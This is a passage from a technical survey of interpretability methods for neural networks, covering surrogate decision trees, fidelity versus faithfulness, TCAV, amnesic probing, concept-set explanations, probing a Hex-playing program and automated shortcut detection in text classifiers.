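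Control experiments also support the masks. Masks that Hada and colleagues built from a sparse linear classifier, or from the tree with one neuron per split, failed to force the chosen class. When they mixed the activations with a rotation, much as Bau and colleagues had done, they could not find an equally accurate tree that used few neurons. Still, forcing the answer "husky" shows only that certain neurons can produce it, and the network may normally use other neurons as well to recognise huskies.

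*Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025) developed the method further. It examined LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. A tree with 12 end points and 1,298 non-zero weights replaced layers with 59,134 parameters. Its test error was 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the original network's.

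Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also mapped which parts of the image influence each split. The split between sneakers and bags uses 32 of the 400 activations, mostly from the top left of the image, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap above the toe. The network had classified one oddly shaped bag without that corner as a shoe. When they drew the corner in, both the tree and the network classified it as a bag.

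One edited picture is weak evidence, but it tests the network directly. It also suggests the network may be using a shortcut, since a filled corner doesn't make something a bag. A shoe facing the other way would have its heel in that corner, so mirrored pictures would be a good further test.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán cannot yet train the network and the tree together, because small changes to the weights usually leave the tree's answer unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. Soft trees avoid this problem, but they send every input down all the paths at once, which makes the decision hard to trace. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that extracts trees efficiently, assuming the activations linearly encode every partial path through the tree. For stop signs, a linear probe would have to detect "red and octagonal" as well as "red".

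### What does retraining gain?

Another approach is to build the tree into the network. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021), in *NBDT*, replaced the final layer with a neural-backed decision tree. The original layer had a vector of weights for each class, and they formed the tree by repeatedly pairing the most similar vectors. They gave each inner node the average of the vectors below it. At each node, the branch whose vector best matches the image's activations gets the highest probability. The tree multiplies the probabilities along each path and predicts the class with the highest product. They then retrained the network with an additional loss that penalises the tree's errors.

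The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on three image collections.

| Images | Original network | Tree without retraining | Tree with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

With many classes, the tree is accurate only if the network is retrained. Retraining also improved accuracy in telling animals from vehicles, for classes the network had never seen, from 66% to 75%. But the tree then describes the retrained network, not the original. To check a network already in use, one has to build the tree without retraining, and that tree is 14 to 19 percentage points less accurate on the two harder collections. Even with retraining, the tree doesn't explain anything below the final layer.

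Wan and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the network's mistakes by asking them to pick which of three images it had misclassified. Participants succeeded in 237 of 600 cases with the tree's decisions and in 87 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an answer. Random guessing would succeed in about 200, so the trees helped only a little. In another test, with very blurred images, 52% of responses agreed with the tree, although it was right for only 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues count this agreement as greater trust, but much of it was misplaced.

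In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) retrained networks with a loss that encourages each filter in the top convolutional layers to respond to a single part of an object, such as a bird's head. The training needed no part labels, but they then had to assign each filter to a part, in some cases by hand.

They built their tree by calculating how much each filter contributed to the network's score for each image, then repeatedly merging images with similar contributions. The resulting tree has no yes/no questions. One group might contain standing birds, which the network recognises mainly by their heads, and another might contain flying birds, which it recognises by their wings.

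For VGG-16 on bird pictures, a tree with about five top-level groups was 91.5% accurate, compared with 96.5% for the network. The contributions the tree assigned to the filters overlapped with the actual ones by only 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. With 430 groups, the overlap rose only to 0.37. The retraining also doesn't work for networks with skip connections, which carry activations past some layers, so it can't be used on the ResNets.

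### Naming what a split detects

Whichever tree we use, someone has to work out what its splits respond to. Wan and colleagues took names from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so a node above "dog" and "cat" is named "mammal". But WordNet has no good names for visual properties such as "cylindrical" or for settings such as "in water", and a network may well split on these.

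A longer version of the paper, *NBDT* (2020), describes a way to test a node's name. The test runs images of new classes that fit the name through the node and counts how many go the expected way. For a node named "animal or vehicle", 80–95% did. But a tree placed 88% of seashore pictures among the vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly as ships, although the pictures contained no vehicles. "Vehicle" was at best an incomplete name for what that branch detected.

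*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that propose meanings for parts of a language model and check them by changing activations. A proposed meaning can still be wrong, so it needs a test that could rule out other meanings.

For the sign network, a split that separates stop signs from all other signs could respond to the shape, the lettering or a coloured square. Artificial signs like those of Dankworth and colleagues could show which. If blue octagons without lettering or a square fall on the same side of the split as stop signs, the split responds to the shape. The reviewer needs labelled images for this, but only to test the splits already in the tree.

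## Does a tree that agrees with the network explain it?

Researchers usually judge a surrogate tree by how often it gives the same answer as the network. A tree with a high score predicts the network's answers well on similar data, but the network may reach those answers in a completely different way.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Let T(x) be the tree's answer for image x, f(x) the network's answer and y the true label. For n test images,

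accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[T(x) = y]

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[T(x) = f(x)]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network and a tree each classify 90 of 100 signs correctly. If they make the same ten mistakes, the fidelity is 100%. If their mistakes are on different signs, it is 80%.

Fidelity needs a baseline, just as a probe's score does. If the network classifies only 5 of 100 signs as stop signs, a "tree" with no questions that always answers "other sign" has a fidelity of 95%. For numerical outputs, such as a predicted price, the usual measure is R², which corrects for this:

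R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − T(x))² / Σ (f(x) − m)²

Here m is the average of the network's outputs, so a surrogate that always gives this average scores 0.

Faithfulness has no such formula, because it concerns the process that produces the answers. A program that multiplies two digits and a program that looks up the product in a table always give the same answer, but an accurate description of how one works would be wrong about the other.

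*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) showed how far accuracy and fidelity can diverge, using linear models instead of trees as surrogates. On medical insurance cost data, a small network reached an R² of 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear model trained on the true costs reached 0.78. A linear surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the true costs.

The surrogate probably did worse than the other linear model because it copied some of the network's errors, which is acceptable in a surrogate meant to check the network. But the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is surprisingly large. If both models were least-squares fits to the same data, it would mean that a linear correction could remove most of the network's error, so differences in fitting may also have contributed. The surrogate's omissions are more worrying than the errors it copied, because the network's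 advantage over a simple model lay in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate didn't match.

### Several trees can fit equally well

Suppose a network classifies 50 of 100 photographs as cars. All 50 show both a wheel and a road, and the other 50 show neither. A tree that tests only for wheels and a tree that tests only for roads both have a fidelity of 100%, so the algorithm has to choose between them arbitrarily. A reader of the first tree would think that the network recognises cars sensibly, and a reader of the second would suspect a shortcut. Photographs of cars on grass or of empty roads would help to decide between the trees, because the two trees classify them differently, but more photographs of the original kind would not.

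The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes algorithms that list all the small decision trees whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. The list can become too long to use, so a 2025 method produces the trees in order, starting with the best, and lets the user stop early.

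These algorithms normally use the true labels, but they should work just as well with the network's answers. If "octagonal" appears in every tree on the list, its presence is not an accident of how the algorithm chose its questions. In the car example, the list would contain both the wheel tree and the road tree, so the reviewer would at least know not to trust either.

Either concept can be the root of the "red and octagonal" tree, so the root also doesn't show which concept the network computes first, or whether it computes them separately.

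### Wrong labels and high fidelity

Each question in a concept tree tests the output of a probe. If the probe named "wheel" responds to roads, correcting its name would not change the tree's fidelity.

A faulty probe can even raise fidelity. Suppose a network uses roads to recognise cars. Among 100 photographs, 40 show cars on roads, 10 show cars on grass and 50 show dogs indoors, and the network classifies only the 40 with roads as cars. An accurate wheel probe finds wheels in all 50 photographs of cars, so a tree that answers "car" whenever there is a wheel has a fidelity of 90%. If the wheel probe is faulty and detects roads instead, the same tree has a fidelity of 100%. Anyone who chose between the two probes by fidelity would pick the faulty one and wrongly conclude that the network recognises cars by their wheels.

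Probe errors also accumulate along a path. The lowest accuracy that Chyung and colleagues accepted for a probe in their tree was 75%. If three such probes make independent errors, all three are right for only 42% of images (0.75³), and five are all right for only 24%. To get all three right for 90% of images, each probe would need an accuracy of about 97%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since the probes read the same activations. Depending on how much the errors overlap, all three probes could be right for anywhere from 25% to 75% of images.

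The tree can still agree with the network far more than 42% of the time, because it learned from the probes' outputs, including their errors. If the wheel probe usually misses the wheels of trucks, the tree can learn to answer "truck" when the probes report metal and no wheel. Its answer then matches the network's, but its path wrongly describes the truck as having no wheels.

### What an average leaves out

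Fidelity also depends on the images used to measure it. If a tree and a network agree on all of 10,000 ordinary road photographs, they probably disagree on fewer than 0.03% of photographs like these. But testing more such photographs would not show how the network classifies a blue octagon, because none of them contains one.

Eshbaugh also trained a network and its linear surrogate to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested both outside that range. Within it, the surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65. The R² fell to 0.29 for the lowest 10% of incomes but stayed at about 0.65 for the highest 10%. In that highest group, however, the network's typical error was almost 80% larger than in the middle range, and the surrogate became the better predictor of prices. The surrogate's steady match with the network therefore did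 not reveal that the network had become unreliable. Because an R² of 0.65 is a fairly loose match, the experiment is only a rough guide to how a closer surrogate would behave.

A tree with high overall fidelity can also be unreliable at a particular leaf, or end point. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a tool for asking questions about decision trees, defines fidelity separately for each leaf as the estimated probability that the network gives the same answer as the tree for an input that reaches that leaf. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test images reach the leaf for red octagons without lettering, and the network disagrees with the tree on ten of them. The tree agrees with the network on only half of these signs, but the ten disagreements lower its overall fidelity by just one percentage point.

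Deeper trees usually have higher fidelity, but they are harder to read and leave fewer images at each leaf. If 1,000 test images are spread evenly over the 1,024 leaves of a full ten-level tree, most leaves get one image, which is too few to estimate how often the tree and the network agree there.

### Do simple trees keep up with deeper networks?

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured how closely small surrogates can match a network with four hidden layers around a single input. They used LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each and fits a simple model to these outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. As surrogates, they compared linear models, ordinary trees and soft trees, which have gradual splits. The table shows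 the R² between surrogate and network for five of their eight datasets.

| Data | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos then varied the number of hidden layers. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had two or three hidden layers, but soft trees held up much better. They suggest that ordinary trees fail because each split tests a single input against a fixed threshold, which poorly matches the curved boundaries of a deeper network. With soft trees, however, repeated runs on the same input can give different explanations. For the digits, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.82 for soft trees and 0.96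 for ordinary trees.

These trees split on raw inputs, such as a pixel's brightness or a patient's measurements. A concept tree takes its inputs from deep inside the network, after the earlier layers have done much of the computation, so its agreement with the network may drop less as layers are added. Still, if an ordinary tree can't match a four-layer network even near a single input, a small tree's match to a whole image classifier needs to be measured carefully.

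### Trees that match a model exactly

The choice of test images would matter much less if a tree provably matched the model on every input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that takes a random forest, or a similar set of trees, and finds the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer as the whole set.

The thresholds in all the voting trees divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and the vote is the same everywhere within a box. The algorithm therefore only has to consider the boxes, but ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion of them. Vidal and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even checking whether a given tree matches the set is NP-hard. Their algorithm nevertheless found the smallest tree for many practical datasets.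 Such a tree can still be too large to understand, as *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes, and many of its regions do little to classify the data.

In 2020, Vidal and colleagues considered an exact match typically out of reach for neural networks. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) has a proof that every feedforward ReLU network, in which activations only pass forward, has an exactly equivalent tree. Take a network with one hidden neuron that computes

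ReLU(r + o − 1)

where r and o measure from 0 to 1 how red and how octagonal a sign is. The equivalent tree asks whether r + o is greater than 1. If so, its output is r + o − 1, and otherwise it is 0. For a larger network, the tree asks in turn whether each neuron is on. Once it has all the answers, the rest of the calculation is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each neuron can double the number of paths, so 20 neurons can produce about a million.

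In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) avoid building most of these paths. They run the training data through the network, record which neurons are on for each example and build only the branches that occur. From tests on three small non-image datasets, they project that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes. An earlier exact method would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. Their method would still need a projected 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, and they warn that image tasks may remain too demanding.

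Their trees follow the network's calculation neuron by neuron, so they do more than reproduce its answers, but they are almost impossible to read. Each question compares a weighted sum of the input features with a threshold, and for a photograph those features are the pixels. A tree can also have nearly as many paths as there are training images, since almost every image had its own pattern of on and off neurons in the first layer of Mouton and Davel's digit networks. Monke and colleagues therefore use the tree to calculate how much each input feature matters.

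Building only the branches that occur for the training images also brings back the problem of unusual inputs. A blue octagon might activate a combination of neurons that no training image did, so the tree would need a new branch. A reviewer can work out that branch from the network's weights, but only after thinking to check a blue octagon.

Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise that requires an exact match only for plausible inputs, which would exclude the vast number of images that look like random noise. For the sign network, someone would still have to decide whether a blue octagon is plausible.

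### The tree as a hypothesis

A surrogate can be useful even if nobody can prove that it matches the network. A reviewer can treat it as a hypothesis and test its predictions. For example, if a tree outputs "stop sign" only for signs that are both red and octagonal, the reviewer can test whether the network classifies a blue octagon as something else.

REASONX can help find such tests. Given an input and a tree, it searches for the most similar input for which the tree gives a different answer, subject to conditions the user sets. For a stop sign, the user might require the shape to stay the same, and the result could be a blue octagon. State and colleagues stress that conclusions from a surrogate carry over to the network only if its fidelity is high. Running the altered input through the network would check whether the tree and the network agree on the input that the conclusion depends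 on. But REASONX works on tables of data, so someone would still have to produce a picture of the blue octagon.

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If the network classifies a clear picture of a blue octagon as a stop sign, the red-and-octagonal tree is wrong about at least that kind of sign. If the network gives the answer the tree predicted, other trees may have predicted it too. Tests of the network's answers alone can't fully establish that a tree is faithful, because faithfulness concerns how the network reaches those answers.

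### Concept contributions that add up exactly

Instead of fitting a surrogate afterwards, researchers can build a network whose score for each class is an exact sum of concept contributions. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, did this for image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They started with B-cos networks, in which each unit computes

output = (w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

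Here x is the unit's input, w is its weight vector scaled to length 1, and B is a constant. A larger B makes the output fall more sharply when the input points in a different direction from the weights. For any one input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The same is true of many such layers in a row.

They then inserted a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 features between two layers, so the later layers receive only its reconstruction of the activations. Each class score is therefore exactly the sum of the features' contributions. In one example, a feature that responds to yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

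The change reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed features one by one, starting with the largest contribution. The score for the network's top answer fell faster than when they ordered the features by earlier estimates of importance. In a separate test, 38 volunteers rated the features as much easier to interpret than the B-cos network's own channels. The contributions can also help explain mistakes. When the network classified a basketball picture as volleyball, features for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both scores.

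The contributions sum exactly to the output for a given image, but they don't directly predict what the output would be if a concept were absent. Suppose a unit with B = 2 gives equal weight to "red" and "octagonal". If both inputs are 1, the output is 1.41, and each concept contributes 0.71. Removing the red lowers the output to 0.50, not 0.71, because it also changes the cosine.

The features also come without names. A name such as "yellow" is someone's interpretation of the images that activate a feature, and it can be wrong in the same way as a probe's name. FaCT depends on the B-cos design, so a reviewer can't use it to trace the decisions of an ordinary network already in use.

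## Does the network use the concepts it encodes?

A network can encode a concept that has no effect on its answers. Suppose the last layer of the sign network has two activations, a₁ for octagons and a₂ for the STOP lettering. If the network calculates its score for "stop sign" as 3a₂, a probe can read the shape perfectly from a₁, but changing a₁ does not change the score.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by shifting the activations towards the concept, removing the concept from them, or building inputs that the network should get right only if it has the concept.

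### Readable but useless

Language models can encode concepts that don't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. Probes on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. After training on the same amount of ordinary data, accuracy was 82.9%.

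The software that sorted the sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so it probably missed some present-tense sentences. But most of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained on other text and already reflected tense. With random starting vectors, the probes' accuracy fell to about 63%, again whether or not tense could help with the task.

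Ravichander and colleagues avoided both problems with an artificial task. The network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet probes detected it well above chance. They detected it less well in networks with fewer units, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep useless information.

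### A step along the concept vector

TCAV measures how a class score responds to a small step along the concept vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define the sensitivity of a class to a concept, for an image x, as

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and h is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into a score for the class. The gradient ∇h lists how fast that score changes with each activation. In the example above, the gradient is (0, 3). The vector for "octagonal" should be (1, 0), which gives a sensitivity of 0. But if every octagon in the concept dataset has the lettering, the probe may learn (0.71, 0.71), which gives a sensitivity of 2.1. TCAV therefore needs a probe that has learned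 the right concept.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

If a step towards "red" raises the stop-sign score for 90 of 100 stop signs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Even a vector fitted to randomly chosen images has some TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random images, and kept the result only if the average score differed significantly from 0.5. *Best of both worlds* (2021) describes a similar check that compares the scores of the concept's vectors with those of vectors for random concepts. In one network, this kind of testing eliminated a layer where "dotted" had seemed important for zebras, and "striped" always ranked first in the results that passed. The testing does not protect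 against a second feature that always appears with the concept. If every octagon in the dataset has lettering, all 500 vectors will include the lettering, and the score will still be very consistent.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a problem where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with written captions. The captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. To find out what the networks relied on, they removed the captions from the test pictures. All four still recognised cabs well, and TCAV gave the cab's appearance a high score. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on appearance, and TCAV gave appearance a higher score. Fifty people who used saliency maps to answer the same question were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

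They then examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1 (mild), TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 (moderate). The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and its use of this sign is a plausible cause. A doctor they consulted wanted the network to give the sign less weight in mild cases.

TCAV counts only the sign of S because, as *Best of both worlds* explains, nobody knows in advance how large S should be. So a concept that raises the class score by a trivial amount in every image gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which concerns attacks designed to fool concept-based tools, describes a version that averages the values of S instead of counting their signs.

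A small step can also miss a concept the network uses. Suppose a network's stop-sign score is the smaller of 1 and r + o, where r and o measure from 0 to 1 how red and how octagonal the sign is. For a clear stop sign, r + o is 2, so a small change in r or o leaves the score at 1. TCAV would measure no sensitivity to redness or octagonal shape, even though the score depends only on those two concepts.

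### Removing the concept

Ablation makes a larger change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical concepts from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, and measured how well it could still predict words. For a concept vector w of length 1 and activations a, the basic step is

a′ = a − (a · w) w

which leaves nothing of the activations along w. Other directions may still reveal the concept, so they trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

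The table gives their results for BERT's last layer. The starting accuracy is high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. The last column is a control in which they removed the same number of directions, chosen at random.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After removing the concept | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
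| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across six concepts, Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a concept's probe accuracy and its importance for predicting words. Six concepts are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a concept can be easy for a probe to read at a layer and still be unimportant for prediction there.

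Phrase starts may still matter in earlier layers. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, removing them from some middle layers slightly reduced accuracy. Later layers can also restore what an ablation removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can apparently recover the concept from what remains. An ablation that changes nothing, especially in an early layer, is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

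Ablation can also remove too much. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, which would damage almost any ability. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the concepts. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the concept. With 45 parts of speech, for example, word accuracy was 14.6% after removing the concept and 4.9% after removing random directions, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used the concept.

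They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activations and those of all the others. LEACE makes the smallest change that removes everything a linear probe could use. Both passed the control for all three concepts. For the 45 parts of speech, accuracy fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while removing 45 random directions left it at about 94%.

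These results are much better evidence that BERT uses grammar, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the removal method. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points in the original experiment, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The control has also become easy to pass, because removing 12 random directions out of 768 hardly changes the activations. A stricter control would remove a concept that is just as readable but irrelevant to the task.

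### Which sets of concepts are enough?

Removing one concept at a time fails to reveal which concepts a network uses if either of two concepts is enough for the classification. The table shows how two sign networks would classify an ordinary stop sign after each removal.

| Removed from the activations | Network using "red and octagonal" | Network using "red or octagonal" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | other sign | stop sign |
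| Octagonal | other sign | stop sign |
| Both | other sign | other sign |

Removing only one concept at a time would wrongly suggest that the second network uses neither. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) avoid this mistake in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* by searching for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the network's answer when they erase every other concept. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the answer while all other concepts stay. Both must be minimal, so no concept in the set can be left out.

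For the "and" network, the abductive explanation is {red, octagonal}, and {red} and {octagonal} are each contrastive explanations. For the "or" network, {red} and {octagonal} are each abductive explanations, and {red, octagonal} is the contrastive explanation. The method can therefore show when a network combines the right concepts incorrectly.

A set of 200 concepts has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, too many to check one by one. Canizales and colleagues make the search manageable by assuming that once the network gives its original answer, restoring another erased concept never changes that answer. They report evidence for this in their networks, but it need not always hold. For example, a network might classify a blue octagon with the word STOP as a stop sign. The octagon alone might be enough for that answer, restoring "blue" might change it, and then restoring the lettering might change it back.

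The researchers examined three image networks (CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19) on everyday photographs and satellite images, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. For each network, they explained one group of images that it classified correctly and one group that it misclassified in the same way. A single image could have hundreds of explanations, but in most groups ten or fewer were enough to cover every image. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger sets.

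Canizales and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which concepts were relevant to each class. Explanations with relevant concepts were more common than those with irrelevant ones, but many had both. One of the most widely applicable explanations for ships was {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}. The sea is a plausible shortcut, since most photographs of ships include water, but sausage is harder to explain. For satellite images of crop fields, the concept "fairy" was a sufficient explanation by itself.

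The network is very unlikely to use the concept of fairies to recognise fields. Canizales and colleagues took their concept vectors from text descriptions and used linear maps to translate between each network's activations and CLIP's, so a vector may not match its name. They suspect that poor maps could explain why VGG19 had the most irrelevant concepts. One of their three erasure methods changed many of VGG19's answers before anything had been erased, so they did not use that method for VGG19. A strange explanation is therefore a reason to look at the images and test the concept vector before suspecting the network.

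The result also depends on which concepts are in the vocabulary. If a network relied on a coloured square that was not in the vocabulary, erasing all the listed concepts might leave the answer unchanged. The empty set would then be enough to preserve the answer, and a reviewer should suspect that the vocabulary lacks something important.

### Concepts in the game of Hex

Behavioural tests check what the model does, without changing its activations. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compared such tests with probes on a program that plays Hex. Hex players take turns filling the cells of a hexagonal grid, here 9 by 9. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and White the left and right.

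The program has the same design as AlphaZero. A network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to explore how the game could continue before choosing a move. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search selects. The program won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a strong Hex program, although Black can always win with perfect play.

Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Six more concepts are larger patterns of this kind, connections to an edge, and "ladders", in which one player keeps pushing along an edge and the other keeps blocking. The last two are dead cells and captured cells, which aren't worth filling.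 A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already.

The probing experiment used 2,500 generated boards per concept. Boards without the concept had the same pieces scattered at random, so counting pieces would not help. A linear probe was trained on every layer, and a control probe was trained on boards whose cells had been shuffled in a fixed way. Shuffling preserves the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. The measure for each concept was how much the real probe outperformed the control.

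The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. In a bridge test, White fills one of the two cells, and Black must immediately fill the other or lose the game. The program passed a dead-cell or captured-cell test if it finished the game without filling those cells.

By the end of training, the probes could detect the helpful patterns and the program could use all of them to win. Both methods also showed that the program was weaker on cells not worth filling. Its probe scores for these were lower, and in 25% of the tests it still wasted a move on one.

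Those wasted moves don't prove that the program lacked the concept. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so a pointless move in a won game carried no penalty. From one winning position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games. It also passed fewer of the tests for helpful patterns when Lovering and colleagues used positions where a slower win was also possible. A behavioural test can reveal a missing concept only when using that concept would increase the model's reward.

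The methods gave conflicting results for ladders. The program used them successfully, but the probes barely outperformed the control. Ladders occur along the edges in only a few arrangements, so a probe can apparently detect them even on a shuffled board. The small difference is therefore due more to the control than to the program.

The two kinds of test also showed improvement at different times when Lovering and colleagues ran them on versions of the program saved during training. Play began to improve about halfway through, before probe accuracy did, though both levelled off near the end. The search passed the tests of play earlier in training than the network's own suggested moves did. It seems that the search found the right replies first and the network then learned the concepts by imitating it.

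This makes the early passes poor evidence about the network. In a forced position, a wrong reply loses almost at once, so a search can find the right one by looking a few moves ahead, without any concept of a bridge. The network's own suggestions are better evidence, but they could also come from a more general rule, because every test of a helpful pattern requires the program to interrupt a chain that is about to win, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge.

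The probes worked best in the last layers for patterns that could decide the game immediately, and in the middle layers for patterns that would only help later. Lovering and colleagues did not take the natural next step of ablating these layers, so they could not show that the program played the right move because of what the probes had detected. For Othello, researchers have tested this link by changing the activations to encode a different board and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match.

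### Editing a shortcut out of the input

A behavioural test can also start from an ordinary input and change only the feature being tested. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this in *UNMASK* for text classifiers, including BERT and its successor RoBERTa. One task was the same kind of sentence comparison that Ravichander and colleagues used.

A language model first read training examples without their labels and proposed patterns that might act as shortcuts. It wrote each pattern, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *never* or *not*", as a short program that returns true or false. Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty and duplicate rules from the 625 candidates, which left 172. They then selected the top ten from those whose link with a label held up in two separate sets of examples.

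They then checked whether each classifier relied on these patterns. They first took examples where the answer associated with the pattern was wrong and measured whether the classifier chose that answer unusually often. If it did, they had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a different language model checked the rewrites. They counted the shortcut as confirmed if the classifier's confidence in the associated answer fell significantly, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

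Tests confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effect was for sentence pairs that share more than two words, where removing the overlap lowered the probability of "follows from the first" by 15 points. Three patterns that BERT used to detect contradictions had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models had the same training data.

The pattern most strongly linked to a label was "*always* or *every* in the first sentence, *never* or *no* in the second". It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but neither network passed the final test for it. This result is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's point that a network doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data, though the point is true in general. The average drop was still 7.4 points, nearly as large as for ordinary negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions,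 so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

The result for film reviews was more clearly negative. Words such as "terrible" and "excellent" predicted the rating well, but Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed none of the 13 word patterns they could test, and the average effects were below 1 point. The edits had to remove particular words without changing whether the review was positive or negative. BERT evidently did not depend on those exact words.

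On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, they confirmed all ten patterns. Removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 48 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, 67 points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so it is hard to call this pattern a shortcut. The test can show that a classifier uses a feature, but a person has to decide whether it should use that feature.

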